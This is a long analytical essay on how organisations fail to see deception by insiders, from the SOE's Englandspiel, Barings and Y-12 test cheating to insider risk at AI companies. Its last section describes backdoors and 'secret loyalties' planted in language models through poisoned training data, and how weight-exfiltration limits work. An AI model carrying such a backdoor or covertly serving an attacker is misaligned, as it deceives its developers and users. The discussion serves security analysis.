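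Sources differ on how many agents SOE lost. Becker and Becker (2024), in *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen*, a Dutch history of the secret services involved, say that the Germans captured 51 SOE agents. Lashmar and Staerck report that SOE sent 56 by October 1943, of whom eight survived. In 1953 a British member of parliament said that the Germans had captured 54 and executed 47 of them at the Mauthausen concentration camp. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, called these figures "substantially correct" (Hansard, 1953), but the 47 seem to include seven British prisoners who died there with the Dutch agents. According to TracesOfWar, the Royal Air Force also lost 12 aircraft and 83 men on flights to the Netherlands.

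### How SOE explained the missing checks

After the war, British officials gave three reasons why SOE had not concluded from the missing checks that its agents had been captured. Many messages arrived so garbled that nobody could tell whether the check was there. Agents often forgot their instructions. And SOE's experience in other countries suggested that a missing check proved little. Lauwers, however, told a Dutch parliamentary inquiry that his instructors had taught the check as *the* way to report a capture. If both accounts are right, SOE taught its agents to rely on a signal that its headquarters did not take seriously.

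Blizard's explanations were reasonable for a single message. But according to TracesOfWar, SOE looked into each omission separately and did not compare messages over a longer period. A nervous operator might forget his check once in 20 messages, though that is a high estimate for a man who had just sent it correctly 17 times in a row. At that rate, if the lapses were independent, the chance of him omitting it from any given three messages in a row would be 1 in 8,000. A faulty transmitter could have caused a run of omissions, but it would probably have garbled the rest of the text too.

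MI6 reacted very differently to a missing security check. In early 1942, the Germans made one of its captured agents transmit, and MI6 broke off contact when he left out his check. It broke off contact again in October, when the Germans tried to use another agent's radio.

SOE's clearest internal warning came from Leo Marks, who was responsible for the security of its codes. *The lighter side of sabotage* (Rouse, 1998), a review of Marks's memoir, reports that 20 percent of the messages reaching SOE early in 1943 were indecipherable, often because frightened or hurried operators had made mistakes in coding them. All of the Dutch messages could be deciphered. At the usual rate, the chance of receiving 30 decipherable messages in a row would have been about 1 in 800. Marks concluded that German experts were encoding the Dutch messages in the comfort of an office.

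Marks tested this by sending a muddled message that only an expert cryptographer could read. A real agent would have asked London to repeat it, but no request came. His superiors said they were still unconvinced. He was only 22, spoke no Dutch and had never worked in the field, according to The Independent's *Thursday Book*, another review of the memoir.

Marks published his memoir half a century later, and his first report on the subject is missing from the archives. His memory of flawless Dutch messages is hard to reconcile with the official excuse that many were too garbled to show a check. But the officials were describing 1942, and by early 1943 German operators had taken over some of the radios. In any case, Marks was not the first to raise doubts. SOE's own postmortem found that someone had expressed serious doubts as early as July 1942 and that the section's chief had ignored them.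 It criticized a "failure when suspicion had once been aroused to test suspicions".

In June 1943 a message from the Netherlands reported that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists. SOE investigated, but according to Becker and Becker it mainly questioned whether the source was reliable. Two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped that August and sent a full account from Switzerland. Giskes had already radioed that the two men were now working for the Germans. When they reached England in February 1944, the British detained them and later put them in Brixton prison. On 1 April Giskes ended the deception with an uncoded message thanking SOE's officers for their "long and successful co-operation".

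### Did London know?

Many people in the Netherlands could not believe that professionals had made such a mistake. According to a popular theory, the British had discovered the deception early and kept sending agents to mislead the Germans. A Dutch parliamentary commission led by Leendert Donker, a lawyer and member of parliament, heard more than 200 Dutch witnesses on the wartime secret services. In July 1950 it reported serious errors but no treason. Donker could now cite British witnesses against the theory that the British had knowingly sacrificed the agents.

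These witnesses had not spoken freely. Becker and Becker show that British officials chose whom Donker met in London, sat in on the conversations and told the witnesses they could withhold information. One official present thought Donker mainly wanted support for conclusions he had already reached. According to Hansard, the British also gave the commission a summary of their own inquiries, which appeared as an annex to its report. After the war MI6 burned the telegrams SOE had exchanged with its agents, so nobody can check Lauwers's claim that he also worked the word "caught" into his messages.

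The jurist Jo Wolters revived the theory in a 2003 dissertation, arguing that MI6 and the committee in charge of British double agents had run the deception without telling SOE's Dutch section. Becker and Becker reply that no established fact supports this. The theory also makes little military sense, because the Allies did not choose an invasion site until 1943, so in 1942 the British had no plan that these agents' deaths could have protected. Error is a much more likely explanation, since the Germans ran similar radio games in France and Belgium, where captured agents often left out their checks and the British carried on regardless.

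British officials privately came to much the same view in 1949. Ivo Mallet of the Foreign Office listed four possible explanations: treason, a plan to wipe out the agents, a plan to build up a double agent, and simple stupidity, laziness or carelessness. He thought the last was the least unlikely. The Foreign Office also noted that people who run secret operations resist the idea that the enemy has their agent. Some had gone on believing in an agent when all the evidence was against him.

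### Reports from sources the CIA suspected

SOE's officers trusted their agents, but the CIA passed on reports from Soviet sources that some of its own officers knew or suspected were under KGB control. After Ames betrayed the agency's real sources, the KGB sent it false ones and forced some of the captured agents to cooperate. One KGB officer, Aleksandr Zhomov, offered to tell the CIA which future volunteers would be plants, on condition that it treated them as genuine so that nobody would suspect him. The CIA agreed and paid Zhomov, who was working for the KGB all along. He disappeared in 1990.

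Frederick Hitz, the CIA's inspector general, and a separate damage-assessment team reported on the affair in 1995. The team identified about 900 reports from 1985 to 1994 for review and found that 95 from suspect sources had gone to policymakers without the warning that CIA rules required. The agency believed that 35 of the 95 came from double agents, and 11 of those reached presidents, according to Senator Arlen Specter. One officer forwarded 16 reports without mentioning that their source was a confirmed Soviet-controlled agent. Hitz held 12 officials responsible, including three former directors, who said they had known nothing about the reports.

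The officers passed on the reports because the Defense Department was pressing for Soviet military information and the division needed to show that it still had sources. Some officers also thought they had screened out the false material, and feared that a warning would distract readers from what was valuable. Part of the material probably was genuine, since the KGB needed to make its agents credible. But readers could not judge the reports properly without knowing where they came from.

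The harm is hard to measure. Early claims that the reports had led the Pentagon to waste billions of dollars did not hold up. John Deutch, the CIA's director, called the reports' effect on purchases negligible or marginal, but said they had played a substantial role in framing the debate about Soviet strength.

### The profits at Barings

Nick Leeson worked in Singapore for Barings, London's oldest merchant bank. He ran both a subsidiary's trading and the office that settled and recorded its trades, so he could decide how his own trades appeared in the books. In July 1992 he opened account 88888, supposedly for small errors, and had a computer consultant leave it out of nearly all the reports sent to London. He hid his losses there until the bank collapsed in February 1995.

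In its 1995 inquiry report, the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision compared the profits Leeson reported with his actual results, in millions of pounds:

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 1993 | 8.8 | 21 |
| 1994 | 28.5 | 185 |
| January and February 1995 | 18.6 | 619 |

Leeson's losses came to £827 million, more than the bank's entire capital.

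Nick Leeson's managers at Barings thought that most of his profits came from arbitrage, buying Japanese share-index futures on one exchange and selling them on another where the price was slightly higher. Arbitrage of this kind carries little risk and usually earns little when competitors are competent. The size of his profits should therefore have worried them, but it seemed to confirm that the bank was doing well. In 1993 the bank's chairman, Peter Baring, told the Bank of England that it was "not actually terribly difficult" to make money in the securities business.

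In 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned that Leeson could override the controls because he managed both trading and settlement. They recommended that someone else take over settlement, and also noted how much the subsidiary's profits depended on Leeson. Managers accepted the recommendation but had not carried it out when the bank failed.

Leeson also kept asking London for cash. Genuine arbitrage should not have needed ever larger sums, because gains on one exchange roughly cancel losses on the other. By 24 February 1995 Barings had sent £742 million. Staff in London could not match his requests to particular clients' trades, but the bank kept paying. When outside auditors found a gap of about £50 million in the accounts, Leeson forged documents to explain it. The auditors accepted his explanation even though one of the documents bore the fax heading "From Nick & Lisa", the names of Leeson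 and his wife.

The Board of Banking Supervision blamed a failure of the most basic controls. Inspectors appointed by Singapore's finance minister went further and concluded that the bank's management either knew about account 88888 or should have known. The second possibility is more plausible, because few managers would knowingly have let Leeson ruin their bank.

### The alerts at Société Générale

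Jérôme Kerviel, a junior trader at the French bank Société Générale, was supposed to take little risk, but he made huge bets on European share indexes and entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel them out. He had worked in the office that processed and checked traders' deals, so he knew how the checks worked. By January 2008 his bets came to about €50 billion. The bank closed them over three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after deducting the profit he had hidden in 2007.

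The bank's own inspectors, who reported in 2008, counted about 75 alerts between June 2006 and January 2008. Many closed when Kerviel said he had made a mistake, cancelled the fictitious trade and replaced it with another. Others closed when he gave a technical explanation, sometimes with a forged email to support it. The inspectors found that control staff had generally followed their procedures. But they had not checked what he told them, even when it was implausible, and had not always told their superiors when the sums were unusually large.

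In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex also asked the bank about Kerviel's trading, including his purchase of 6,000 contracts in about two hours. The bank's compliance staff asked Kerviel for an explanation and based their reply on it. Eurex was not satisfied and wrote again, and the bank sent another reassuring answer.

Unlike Leeson, Kerviel hid most of his profits. He declared €43 million for 2007, enough to impress his managers, and concealed about €1.5 billion that would have been much harder to explain. The inspectors thought even the declared profit was high enough to need questioning.

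The last alert was about trades that seemed far too large for the small German broker named as the counterparty. Kerviel said the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank. This time his colleagues asked Deutsche Bank, which knew nothing about the trades, and they uncovered the fraud within days. They could have checked many of the earlier trades the same way.

Kerviel has always said that his superiors knew what he was doing and tolerated it while he made money. French courts rejected that defence and convicted him. But in 2016 an appeal court cut the damages he owed the bank from €4.9 billion to €1 million, largely because of the bank's own failings.

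### Spending more on a bad decision

People may also defend a source because they chose it themselves. Barry Staw, an American organizational psychologist, tested this in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976). He had 240 business students play the financial officer of an imaginary company. Some chose one of its two divisions to receive $10 million in research money, were told that the division had then done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. The others made only the second decision and were told that a previous officer had made the first.

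Students who had chosen a division that then did badly gave it an average of about $13.1 million of the second sum. In the other three groups, the division chosen earlier got about $8.3 million to $9.4 million. So bad news led people to invest more, mainly when they had made the original decision themselves. Researchers call this escalation of commitment.

Later results are mixed. J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues found no such effect when they adapted the experiment to marketing decisions in 1993. A 2012 review led by Dustin Sleesman combined many studies and found that responsibility for the first decision does increase escalation on average. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues argued in 2009 that much of this effect comes from preference. People who choose a division usually think it is the better one, and they may still think so after a bad year, even if they have no wish to justify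 themselves.

Research in real workplaces is closer to the problem of judging insiders. In 1988 David Schoorman examined appraisals of 354 clerical employees. Supervisors who had helped hire someone and agreed with the decision tended to rate that person higher, while those who had opposed it tended to rate the person lower. In 1997 Staw and two colleagues reported that California banks recognized more bad loans after their senior executives changed. New executives have no past loans of their own to defend, but they also benefit from writing off losses early, while they can still blame their predecessors.

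### Incentives, commitment or ignorance

It matters which explanation is right, because training can correct ignorance but will not help much if a manager's bonus depends on the answer. If monitors simply lack expertise, we would expect them to improve once someone explains the problem, and their mistakes should not consistently favour one side. If the cause is commitment to a past choice, a successor who didn't make it should judge it differently. If the cause is incentives, people who gain nothing from the output should be quicker to doubt it.

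Inexperience could explain SOE's first mistake. Blizard had run the Dutch section for a few months at most when Lauwers's security check disappeared, and he had little to defend. MI6 did better, but it was more experienced and under less pressure to prove its worth, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. By early 1943 ignorance alone could no longer explain SOE's mistakes, because Marks had explained the problem and tested it. SOE's officers believed the false radio messages and distrusted the real escapers, and both mistakes supported the belief that the network was genuine.

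By then SOE's leaders had strong reasons to want the Dutch network to be real. MI6 and the armed forces had repeatedly threatened SOE's independence, and Rouse blames the disaster on SOE's fear for its survival. The Air Ministry, which was losing aircraft over the Netherlands and had long doubted the value of SOE's operations, received an early warning sign in June 1943. The leaders' commitment to the operation may also have mattered, because admitting that the network was fake meant admitting that SOE had delivered dozens of people to the Germans. The change of section chief in September 1942 does not settle whether it did, since the new chief, Seymour Bingham, had been Blizard's deputy.

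The CIA officers already suspected the sources, so ignorance explains little in their case, although they may have overestimated their ability to pick out the false reports. Personal commitment is also a weak explanation, because after the division's chief of reports left, his successors kept omitting the warnings. They faced the same demand for Soviet intelligence and the same need to appear productive.

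At Barings, escalation describes Leeson's behavior better than his managers'. He knew he was losing and kept increasing his bets, whereas they sent more money because they thought he was winning. Some of them also lacked expertise. Ron Baker, who was responsible for Leeson's trading, had little experience of equities and may not have realized how unlikely the profits were. But managers needed no special knowledge to understand the danger of letting Leeson manage both trading and settlement, and the auditors had explained it in writing. Barings paid out about half its profits in bonuses, so managers had a personal reason not to disturb the trader who seemed to be its most profitable. In March 1992, before Leeson had reported any profits, James Bax, who ran the Singapore office, warned that confused lines of responsibility there could end in disaster. Three years later, Bax still ran the office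 and Leeson still managed both trading and settlement.

Incentives are a less convincing explanation for why the control staff at Société Générale missed the fraud, since their pay did not depend on Kerviel's results in the way a trading manager's might. They had narrow tasks, often did not understand his trades, and were questioning someone whose job ranked above theirs. Commitment to earlier choices doesn't explain much either. Kerviel's supervisor left in January 2007, and the replacement, who arrived that April with no earlier choice to defend, also missed the fraud. The new supervisor had never worked as a trader.

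## How organizations keep themselves from knowing

Control staff at Société Générale could have exposed Jérôme Kerviel much sooner by asking the banks he named whether his trades were real. They may never have thought of it. In some organizations, though, people had a fair idea of what a check would show and did not carry it out.

Members of an organization can avoid, discount or fail to pass on information that would upset a belief they share. It is odd to call this self-deception, because an organization has no single mind that could both know something and hide it from itself. Suppose an engineer knows that a part is failing. His manager hears that he has concerns, and the director hears that the matter is in hand and certifies the part as safe. The organization's official position is now false and the engineer knows it, although nobody has told an outright lie.

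### Self-deception or ordinary error

A sceptic could object that "organizational self-deception" is just a grander name for error, and that the term explains nothing if it covers every missed warning sign. Busy people overlook things, and after a disaster almost any oversight can look like a refusal to see.

One way to distinguish deliberate ignorance from carelessness is to ask whether people avoided an easy check that could have changed somebody's mind. The check has to be easy because no organization can check everything. Avoidance is the hardest part to establish, since people seldom write down that they would rather not know. The best evidence is usually a difference in how they treat welcome and unwelcome results. If a laboratory repeats every test its product fails and never repeats one that the product passes, carelessness alone doesn't explain the difference.

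The FBI's neglect of Robert Hanssen's computer searches easily meets the first two conditions. It is much less clear whether anyone avoided looking at them or the idea never came up.

### Bénabou's model of groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink" in 1972 with a study of foreign policy disasters such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how a group can ignore bad news even if each member responds sensibly to his own situation.

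In the model, the members of a joint project all receive the same news about it. Each member either accepts bad news or ignores it, and then decides whether to keep working. While they wait for the outcome, they feel hope or dread, depending on what they expect. The project then succeeds or fails, and each member's result depends partly on his own work and partly on everyone else's. A member who accepts bad news stops working but has to live with the dread, while one who ignores it stays hopeful but wastes his effort and may make the failure worse.

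Anna and Ben are partners in a project that has a 90 percent chance of being sound. Each partner's work produces a gain of 4 if the project is sound and a loss of 4 if it isn't, and they split the gain or loss equally. A partner who works gives up 1. While they wait for the outcome, each feels hope or dread worth 0.7 times the gain or loss they expect. Then they learn that the project is unsound.

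If Ben faces the facts and stops working, Anna can stop too and end up with 0. If she ignores the news, she spends 1 on work and loses 2 as her half of the damage, but expecting a gain of 4 is worth 2.8 to her, so her total is −0.2. She does slightly better by facing the facts.

If Ben ignores the news and keeps working, Anna will lose 2 whatever she does. Facing the facts adds 1.4 of dread, for a total of −3.4. If she ignores the news too, she spends 1 and loses 4. Her hope is a little weaker this time, because someone who habitually ignores bad news can't fully trust her own optimism. She puts the chance that the project is sound at 90 percent, expects a gain of 3.2, and gets 2.24 of hope. Her total is −2.76, so ignoring the news is now the better choice.

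| | Ben faces the facts | Ben ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Anna faces the facts | 0 | −3.4 |
| Anna ignores them | −0.2 | −2.76 |

Whether or not Ben faces the facts, denial leaves Anna 3 worse off through wasted work and extra damage. If Ben faces the facts, denial gives her 2.8 of hope, slightly less than she loses. If Ben is in denial too, it gives her 2.24 of hope and spares her 1.4 of dread, a total of 3.64, which is more than she loses. Ben's choices are the same as Anna's, so each will face the facts if the other does and ignore them if the other does, even though both would be much better off facing them.

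The general condition for this kind of trap is

(1 − *q*) × (*G* + *L*) < *k* × *L*

where *q* is the chance that the project is sound, *G* is the gain if it is, *L* is the loss if it isn't, and *k* is the share of each member's result that depends on other people's work. For Anna and Ben, the left side is 0.1 × 8, or 0.8, and the right side is 0.5 × 4, or 2. When the condition holds, there is a range of sensitivity to hope and dread in which the group can settle into either realism or denial. For Anna and Ben the range runs from about 0.58 to 0.75. Less sensitive partners would face the facts, and more sensitive ones would ignore them.

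Denial spreads in this example because Ben's denial makes the truth worse for Anna. If his work still did some good after the bad news, as when a losing team keeps trying, his optimism would improve her prospects and she would have less reason to deny the truth about them. Bénabou uses this difference to distinguish harmful groupthink from useful morale. He also shows that denial tends to spread down a hierarchy, because a manager's mistakes usually harm workers, who can lose their jobs, more than workers' mistakes harm the manager.

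The trap is most likely where disaster is rare but severe and members cannot easily leave. That describes a spy service fairly well. But the model assumes that everyone receives the same bad news, and evidence about a mole usually reaches only a few people. The model therefore better explains why a whole division might avoid thinking about its lost agents than why one report about Aldrich Ames's money produced no result.

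When Bénabou published the model, he acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied this kind of wishful thinking at the level of a firm. He cited a study of the American housing bubble by Cheng and colleagues, who found that mid-level managers in the mortgage securitization business were more likely to buy a house at the peak than property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. The managers were risking their own money, which suggests that they believed in the boom and weren't just selling it to others. The study does not show that they picked up the belief from one another, which is the model's distinctive claim.

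### People who know but don't say

Members of an organization can also keep a false belief going without believing it themselves. Chris Argyris, an organizational theorist at Harvard, used the term "defensive routines" for habits that protect people from embarrassment or threat and, in doing so, stop the organization from finding out what is causing the trouble.

Chris Argyris's best-known example, in *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977), is a large company that lost more than $100 million on a product before dropping it. At least five people had known for six years that the product was a failure. Three were plant managers who dealt with its production problems every day, and the other two were marketing officials who could see that fixing those problems would make it too expensive to sell. Their warnings were softened as they passed up the hierarchy, and top managers kept praising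 the product, partly to keep it funded, which confused the people below them.

Argyris thought such routines last because nobody can talk about them. A manager tells his staff to be frank but not to bring him problems, and acts as though the two instructions are consistent. Pointing out the contradiction would embarrass him, so his staff don't mention it or the fact that the subject is off limits.

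Argyris drew mainly on companies he had advised and conversations he had recorded, which is good evidence of how defensive routines work but not of how common they are. Members caught in a defensive routine can often be expected to tell the truth to a trusted friend or in an anonymous survey, whereas members in Bénabou's kind of denial would no longer recognize it themselves.

### The Challenger launch and the normalization of deviance

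On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had known for years that the O-rings sometimes came back damaged.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers had followed NASA's rules, and that the problem was how they and the engineers had come to see damage to the O-rings. Many people had concluded that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, and Vaughan had begun with a similar suspicion. The design allowed for no O-ring erosion. When a flight in 1981 showed some, engineers analysed it, concluded that the seal still had a safety margin, and accepted the risk. Later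 flights came back with worse damage, and each time the engineers judged it acceptable, partly because the shuttle had survived. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol engineers recommended waiting until it was warmer. They had seen especially bad O-ring damage after a launch at 53°F. NASA managers challenged their evidence, pointing out that O-rings had been damaged on a warm day too. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and reversed the recommendation.

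The night before the Challenger launch, the engineers compared only flights with damaged O-rings. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later looked at all the flights, and found damage on all four launches with joint temperatures of 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. Anyone with the records could have made this comparison in an hour. Even the engineers trying to stop the launch did not make it, though the result would have helped their case, so the omission looks like an oversight rather than avoidance.

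Vaughan may overstate how normal the damage had come to seem. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his company in writing that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Normalization describes NASA's official position better than it describes Boisjoly's state of mind.

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 fits the idea of avoidance better. Foam struck the wing during launch, as it had struck shuttles many times before without disaster. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for military images of the wing. The manager in charge of the mission stopped the request after finding no official requirement for the pictures, and some managers thought nothing could be done about serious damage anyway. The pictures would have cost NASA little. Investigators later concluded that NASA might have had a chance to rescue the crew if it had learned of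 the damage early in the flight.

### Declining free information

Columbia's managers had complicated reasons for what they did, but a simple experiment shows that some people will turn down information even when they could get it by pressing a button. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Kuang, Dana and Weber asked participants to divide money with a stranger. In the basic version, option A gave the chooser $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave them $5 each. Of the 19 choosers, 74 percent gave up a dollar and took B.

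In another version, A still paid the chooser $6 and B still paid $5, but the chooser did not know which option was better for the stranger, and each was equally likely to be. Choosers could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 percent of the 32 did not. Among the 16 whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, 63 percent took the extra dollar, compared with 26 percent in the basic version.

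These groups were small, but later experiments support the result. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, again found that roughly half of choosers stayed ignorant. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues combined the results of many such experiments and found that about 40 percent of people avoided the information, and that people behaved generously about 16 percentage points less often when they could avoid it.

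Some of the original participants who left the button alone may have just taken the easiest path rather than protected a clear conscience. Zachary Grossman found in 2014 that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively between knowing and not knowing. This matters for institutions because they can change the default, for example by sending a supervisor the record instead of waiting for him to ask for it.

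The experiment also covers a case that Bénabou's model leaves out, in which the harm falls on someone else. The officers who passed Major Hasan on to Fort Hood did not expect to share the consequences. But an official, unlike a student in a laboratory, might have to explain why he didn't look. That could make him more willing to look, or more careful to arrange that nobody offers him the information.

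### Does self-deception help people deceive others?

Officials who have to reassure outsiders may have another reason not to know. In 1976, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar may give himself away while trying to hide what he knows, a risk he avoids if he believes his own story. Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel developed the idea in a 2011 article.

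One objection was that liars hardly need self-deception for protection if people are as poor at spotting lies as Bond and DePaulo found. Von Hippel and Trivers answered that laboratory studies, with strangers and low stakes, understate how often people catch lies in ordinary life. The psychologist Robert Kurzban argued that a person can hold a false belief that happens to be useful without one part of him having deceived another.

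Later experiments support a modest version of the theory. In 2019 Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele reported that people became more overconfident about their test results when they expected to be paid for convincing others they had done well, and that the extra confidence made them more persuasive. With Egon Tripodi, they also found that speakers randomly assigned a side in debating competitions came to think the facts favoured that side.

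Neither study shows that self-deception evolved for this purpose. But the speakers in the debating study had not chosen their side, so their beliefs must have followed from the job they were given. An official whose job is to defend a plant's security record might well come to believe in it the same way, even if he started with an open mind.

### Rehearsed attacks at Y-12

In 2012, three protesters reached a uranium building at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant had had trouble with its security tests years earlier. The Department of Energy, which owns the plant, relied on mock attacks to learn whether the guards could defend it. On 26 June 2003, guards from the contractor Wackenhut faced four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four.

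The department's site manager thought the guards' results were too good to be true and began an inquiry. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the guards' supervisors had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. The Associated Press' *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports a Wackenhut executive's explanation that the two were standing in for absent supervisors, who had seen the same material with others two weeks earlier. If so, more people than those two supervisors knew about the attacks in advance.

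Current and former guards told the inspector general that cheating went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building and wall the attackers would target, and that trucks had been parked in advance to give the defenders cover. They also said guards had put batteries in backwards or smeared mud and Vaseline on the laser sensors that recorded when someone had been "shot". The inspector general found this testimony credible but had no documents to confirm it, and two employees whom witnesses had named denied leaking anything. The evidence for the June 2003 leak is therefore much stronger than the evidence for two decades of cheating.

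Bunn and Sagan write that the guards received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses for the exercises. The Associated Press report suggests that the rating and the fees instead covered Wackenhut's work as a whole in the period through July 2003. The company still had a reason to want its guards to win, and it helped plan their tests.

If the witnesses were right, the guards' conduct was ordinary deception. Whether the department was deceiving itself depends on what it did with the results. The site manager sought the truth when he questioned a result that made his plant look safe. But sensor equipment bought in 2000 produced data that could reveal some kinds of tampering, and nobody had used the data to reconstruct either of the two tests the inspector general reviewed. Doing so would probably have taken little effort, although the plant was still learning to use the equipment.

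### Before and after the 2012 break-in

By 2012 the Y-12 plant had a reputation as one of the most secure in the country and was spending about $150 million a year on security. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) shows that this reputation depended little on anyone checking. Site officials told headquarters every quarter that security was working well, based on the contractors' assessments of themselves. Headquarters then based its high ratings of the contractors on those reports.

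A fixed camera covering the area where the protesters got in had been out of order for about six months. Y-12 had classed its cameras as "security significant" rather than "critical", so repairs could wait. Staff tested equipment only by checking that it sent a signal, so they missed a broken feature that would probably have revealed the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone. Nobody knew how long that feature had been broken.

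Some of this was ordinary neglect. The plant was installing an $85 million security upgrade without hiring more maintenance workers, so repairs fell behind. A different camera showed the protesters on one guard's screen, but he didn't notice them.

A shortage of repairmen explains only part of the failure. Federal and contractor officials received a list of faulty equipment every day, but they did not work out whether the faults together left part of the site exposed. Marking the dead cameras on a map would have taken almost no effort. According to the Washington Post (Priest, 2012), investigators had already warned in classified reports in 2010 that cameras at Y-12 did not work and that guards were poorly trained.

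Federal officials at the site told the inspector general they believed that, under a new system of oversight, they could no longer make the contractor carry out repairs if it had identified the faults and put substitutes in place, such as sending a guard to look. One said they had instructions not to evaluate how contractors did their work. Officials called this approach "eyes on, hands off". At a U.S. House hearing in 2013, the department's leaders said that staff had misinterpreted a reform meant to reduce paperwork. But a congressman quoted a senior official who had said, about a week before the break-in, that he had aspired to "eyes on, hands off" oversight for years.

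Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who led a review of the failures, told the same hearing that the federal staff who assessed the contractors had often spent their careers at the site and identified with its mission. She did not accuse them of hiding anything. They seem to have been much like the debaters who came to believe in their assigned side. An official who thinks he has no power to fix a problem also has less reason to look for it. The unexamined daily list is the closest thing to self-deception among the failures at Y-12, but deliberate avoidance is hard to prove because the officials believed they could not intervene.

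A month after the break-in, the department sent inspectors to test the guards' knowledge. The night before the written test, an inspector found a copy of it in the patrol car of the guard official escorting him. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) traces how it got there. The inspectors had emailed the test to the plant's main contractor for an accuracy check. The contractor forwarded it to the guard company, whose officers passed it down, with the answers, to the people due to take it.

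The officers said they thought the test was a training aid, although it had the word "test" at the top. One had emailed colleagues that it "would not be a good idea for these to be left lying around". The inspector general had no direct evidence that anyone meant to cheat but did not find the officers' account credible. The plant's federal security official had also received the test for comment but said that commenting was not his role. The inspectors rewrote the test, but only because one of them had happened to see a copy in a car.

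## Staff and leaders of AI companies as insiders

A thief at Y-12 would have had to carry uranium past the guards, but an engineer at an AI company can copy its most valuable files from his desk. The originals stay in place, so nobody notices anything missing.

### What an insider could take or change

AI companies fear losing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, more than any other files. Someone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. That is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice the copying or might prefer not to announce it.

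Training methods and chip designs are easier to steal because many engineers need them for their work. People who change jobs also take some of that knowledge with them legally.

An insider could also change what a model is trained to do. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn of "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to work covertly for an attacker in many different situations. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it meets a certain trigger, is simpler. They cite research by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. An employee with access to training data could easily add that many. But the backdoor in that experiment only made the models produce gibberish, so it doesn't show that a lasting loyalty would be as easy to plant.

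### What the companies have published

Most large AI developers now publish safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 11 of them address the security of model weights. The policies cover insiders much less than hackers.

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about what it does not promise. A critical online post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, quotes an earlier version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), since revised. In it, Anthropic promised strong protection against most thieves, including its own employees, but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. That exclusion would have covered Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow. The exclusion was at least honest, since the CIA could not reliably stop such people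 either, but readers who saw only that the policy covered employees could have overestimated the protection it offered.

In May 2025 Anthropic said that access to its model weights required a second person's approval and that it limited how fast data could leave the systems holding them. The speed limit works because weights are large. If they fill two terabytes and a thief can take out 50 gigabytes a day without setting off an alarm, the theft would take 40 days, which gives the company time to notice. The same limit would not protect a few thousand pages of design documents.

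The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had also tightened its security by restricting which employees could discuss certain projects, putting some technology on offline computers and introducing fingerprint checks. Restrictions like these make theft harder, but they also leave fewer colleagues who know enough to see that something is wrong.

Outsiders can learn little from these descriptions about how often the controls catch wrongdoers or how many innocent employees they flag. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the companies' wider safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack independent audits.

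Vetting gets less attention than technology. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on consultations with more than 20 leaders and experts, includes personnel vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities in its agenda, but not among its ten most important priorities. Some of the ten, such as hardware that protects weights while a model is running, would still constrain insiders. Several authors work for companies that sell AI security services, which may bias them towards technical remedies, although RAND had independent reviewers check for this.

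### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who worked on Google's AI data centres, copied confidential files for almost a year, and the company's seemingly thorough insider-risk programme did not expose him. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the programme logged employees' file transfers, compared the location of their badge scans with the location of their logins, and limited network access for staff travelling to China.

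Ding joined Google in 2019. On 21 May 2022, the month he first spoke to the head of a Chinese start-up called Rongshu, he uploaded 129 files to a personal account. He continued until the following spring, and prosecutors counted more than 14,000 pages in all. He pasted text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those. A Google security officer testified that this removed details the monitoring software relied on, such as a document's author and folder, according to The Wire China.

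The software also had about six million uploads and downloads to look at each day. If it had flagged only one in 10,000, investigators would have had 600 alerts a day, nearly all of them false alarms.

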